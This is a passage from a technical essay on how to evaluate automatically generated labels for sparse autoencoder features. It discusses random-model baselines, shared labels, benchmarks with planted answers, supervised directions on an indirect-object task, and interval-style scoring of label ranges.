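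This appears to conflict with the original work, but the tests differed. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Bills and colleagues compared simulation scores with a more resource-intensive test, in which they set neurons to chosen values and measured the effect on the model's output. They concluded that simulation was a reasonable substitute. A neuron can affect the output without having the particular effect its label implies, however, and Huang and colleagues tested for that particular effect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also found that SAE units with lower fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on a test of their effect on output. That test measured how much text generated with the unit turned up increased the probability that a language model assigned to the label.

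Some labels are too vague for any of these tests. One of GPT-4's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether a question mark should count. More than 30% of the labels contained the words "related to". The score for such a label measures one judge's reading of it, and another judge may read it differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A less drastic step would be to publish a few borderline inputs with each label and say whether the label covers them.

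### Good labels for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version they drew every weight at random, keeping the average and spread of the originals. In another they kept the trained token embeddings. In a third they used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

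In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. The scores therefore reflect something other than noise, but it is often present before training.

The most likely explanation is that many units in random models stand for single words. Random weights still turn each token into a consistent pattern, so an SAE can find a unit for "file" in a network that has learned nothing. The label "the word 'file'" is then correct and easy to score. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. They conclude that aggregate scores don't capture how abstract a unit is, and they recommend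 random models as a routine baseline.

Defenders of automatic scoring can fairly reply that the labels for random models are not wrong, because a score measures whether a label fits a unit's activity, not whether training produced the unit. But the result counts against using average scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. The repeatability tests by Gerasimov and colleagues worked better for that purpose, since most stable units disappeared when the weights were random.

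Other measures can also separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable features in the raw entries of activation lists, without an SAE. Its average discovery score was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random one, with similar gaps for Gemma and Mistral. None of 175 candidate features passed the threshold in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The comparison used only one random version of each model.

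Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. In one baseline, the units' decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder stayed random. In a third, training could change each decoder direction only if its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. The baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts by changing units, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. So a benchmark that includes a causal test can still fail to distinguish fully trained SAEs from these baselines.

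The third baseline is only partly random, though. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. The encoder could also learn when each unit should be active, which is what the labels describe.

### One label for many units

All these scores test one unit at a time. A label can pass and still fit dozens of other units, as "plural nouns" did in McCann's preprint of May 2026. McCann measured how much a label narrows down which unit it belongs to. With 722 units, picking one out takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If *n* units share a label, someone who reads it still needs log₂ *n* bits to find the right one. Averaged over all the units, the remaining uncertainty is

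*H*(unit | label) = Σ (*n*ₐ / 722) log₂ *n*ₐ

where the sum runs over the 235 distinct labels and *n*ₐ is the number of units with label *a*. A label that belongs to one unit adds nothing. "Plural nouns" adds (101/722) × 6.66 = 0.93 bits, about a third of the total of 2.85. The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. Since 2 to the power 2.85 is about 7.2, a reader who knows only the label is typically left with about seven candidates.

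Of the 722 units, 593 (82.1%) share their label with at least one other. Human experts wrote these labels, which average about three words. McCann expects automatic labels to be shared more often but has not measured this. The figures also need checking, because the paper describes 470 units from one model and 277 from another, with one duplicate removed, which would make 746 units.

Detection can't reveal the problem. If two units have the same label and are active on the same test texts, they must get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each unit with its closest neighbours:

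1. Find the *k* units whose activity overlaps most with that of unit *f*.
2. For each neighbour *g*, choose pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates *f* but not *g*, and the other activates *g* but not *f*.
3. Give a language model the label for *f* and ask how likely each text is to activate the unit.
4. Record the share of pairs in which the text that really activates *f* gets the higher probability.

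Suppose one unit is active on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour on plural nouns in cookery. The label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer "the vectors are equal" to "the onions are soft", so it should score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the procedure takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection, and McCann has not yet run it.

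The definition doesn't cover cases where one unit is active only when another is. If every text that activates a "dog" unit also activates a "canine" unit, no text activates the first without the second, so step 2 produces no pairs. One would have to compare texts that activate both units with texts that activate only the "canine" unit.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of units that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.0094. This seems much too harsh, because variables in different places may have the same content. A model that detects a plural noun in layer 3 and still uses the information in layer 10 may well have a unit for it in both. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 span at least two layers, and the corpus combines two models, each of which could have its own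 variable for plural nouns. McCann concedes that some of this repetition may be benign.

The complaint about shared labels is stronger as a claim about identification. A label gives a variable's content, and several variables can share a content just as several thermometers can show the same temperature. A researcher can add a variable's layer and number to say which one is meant. Shared labels become a problem for content only when the units behave differently in ways that the label leaves out. The experts attached notes to 70 units, and 39 of the notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which suggests that this also happens. Discrimination scoring would be most useful for those cases.

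### Planting the answer

Another way to check labels is to build a system in which the correct labels are known. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. If the program adds two digits and stores the sum, its author knows where in the network the sum is and what later steps do with it. Anyone can then run a labelling method on the network and compare the labels it produces with the program.

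Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones because the compiler gives each variable its own place. InterpBench, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, contains semi-synthetic transformers that are closer to ordinary models. They learn their weights by gradient descent, with a training penalty for failing to match a chosen program under interchange interventions. A method that fails on these transformers has a serious fault, but because the programs are still short and written by people, success shows only that the method can find variables somebody has already thought of.

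Even here the planted answer is a formula, not a name. If the formula is *x* + *y*, a benchmark that accepts only "sum of the first two digits" would wrongly reject "total minus the third digit", which describes the same quantity.

Some tests use synthetic data instead of a model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues made lists of 100 numbers, each by adding together an average of 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 units and counted how many of the true directions the units matched with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

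| Type of SAE | Equally common directions | Directions with very unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% recovered |

The three types in the second row still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data in the first setting, and all four reproduced about 71% in the second. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. This clearly shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right variables, at least when the variables are like these. Recovery may be easier or harder in language models, because their concepts are related, with some broader than others and many that tend to occur together, while these directions were random and independent. The directions also had no meanings, so the experiment tests only the recovery of variables, not their labels.

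### Borrowing the answer from a task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, wanted a standard for a real language model, so they chose a task that earlier researchers had studied closely in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that occurs once (Mary), the name that occurs twice (John), and which of the two comes first.

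Because the researchers wrote the prompts, they knew every attribute, and could compute a direction for each value directly. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is

**u** = average activation when the single name is Mary − average activation over all prompts

The method rebuilds each activation as the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the prompt. If the activations carry no linear trace of an attribute, that attribute's directions shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, which gives some protection against finding variables that aren't there.

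They then tested whether the model's output depends on these directions. Normally, GPT-2's log-probability for the right name exceeds that for the wrong one by about 3.3. If the gap is still 3.0 when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, the directions get a sufficiency score of 3.0/3.3, or 0.91. A test of necessity removes the rebuilt part from the activations and measures how much the gap shrinks. A test of control edits one attribute, for instance by subtracting the direction for Mary and adding the one for Mike, and checks whether the model behaves as if the prompt had changed.

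The supervised directions passed these tests, so they are a useful standard for SAEs. An SAE meets it if it allows edits that are about as effective and its units fit the known attributes in a way that matches the units' effects, even if it doesn't contain the same directions. By this standard, SAEs contained interpretable units for the task, and some newer types, when trained on the task's own prompts, gave about as much control as the supervised directions.

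This is the best evidence in the section for labels in a trained model, since it ties known properties of the input to effects on the output. But it covers one narrow task with fixed sentence patterns, and each new task needs its own analysis. The standard also depends on which attributes the researchers chose, which they call a crucial modelling decision. They took theirs from the earlier study of the same model. When they tried another set that could in principle express more, the directions learned for it approximated the original ones through something like a change of variables. The tests can therefore show that a set of attributes works, but not that it is the only one that does.

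### Models that put activations into words

Some researchers let a model describe an activation directly, without collecting examples first. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* mentions one version, in which researchers ask a model what a placeholder word means and insert a unit's direction at that word's position. The model then writes the label. Heap and colleagues mention another version by Choi and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B on high-scoring labels to produce a cheap labeller.

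A labeller trained this way has the same limits as the score. If "dog" and "canine" tie on the training excerpts, its training favours neither, and it may pick whichever word is more common. Scoring its labels by simulation afterwards would produce the same tie.

Planted information gives a better check. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues described Activation Oracles, language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested the oracles on models given extra training to instill particular biographical facts or harmful tendencies. The input text didn't mention this information, so an oracle that reported it had either read it from the activations or guessed. Running the oracle on the same text with a model that lacks the information would show how much of the oracle's success comes from guessing.

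A correct answer of this kind supports no stronger conclusion than a successful probe does. Secrets that researchers plant in a few hours of extra training may also be easier to read than what a model learned over months.

### Scoring a range

A range of labels needs a different score from a single label, because a very wide range is almost never wrong. Statisticians judge interval estimates by coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true value, and by width, since narrower intervals are more informative. For labels, width can be the share of new inputs on which the labels in the range disagree, but coverage is harder to measure when nobody knows the true label.

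One solution is to test the predictions that all the labels in a range share. The variable should be active if every label applies to an input and inactive if none does. If only some apply, there is no shared prediction to test. Coverage is then the fraction of shared predictions that turn out right.

In this invented example, 1,000 new images show 300 dogs, 50 wild canines, 350 other mammals and 300 things that aren't mammals. The variable is active on 295 of the dogs, 48 of the wild canines and 5 of the other mammals. In the last column, the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0.1 for no prediction.

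| Description | Definite predictions | Correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,000 | 94.2% | 58 |
| Canine | 1,000 | 98.8% | 12 |
| Dog to canine | 950 | 98.9% | 15 |
| Dog to mammal | 600 | 99.2% | 45 |

"Canine" does best, but a researcher who had to publish before seeing any wild canines could not have known that, and might have chosen "dog". The range from "dog" to "canine" has a penalty only 3 higher than "canine" and 43 lower than "dog". The range from "dog" to "mammal" has the highest share of correct predictions but is a poor description, because it makes no prediction for 400 images. The penalty for making no prediction should depend on the use. For a safety monitor, a missed prediction might matter much less than a wrong one, while for someone sorting millions of units it might not.

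Without the wild canines, "dog", "canine" and the range between them would all get the same score.

Coverage in the ordinary sense can be measured where researchers have planted the formula that a variable computes. They could run the same procedure on several hundred such variables and count how often the range contains a label that matches the planted formula. If it does so 95% of the time, we have some reason to expect similar coverage on other variables, provided that they are about as hard to label. That condition is hard to believe when the planted variables come from compiled networks, and only somewhat easier to believe when they come from semi-synthetic ones.

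Neither measure can choose between "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", since a range that lists both has a width of zero.
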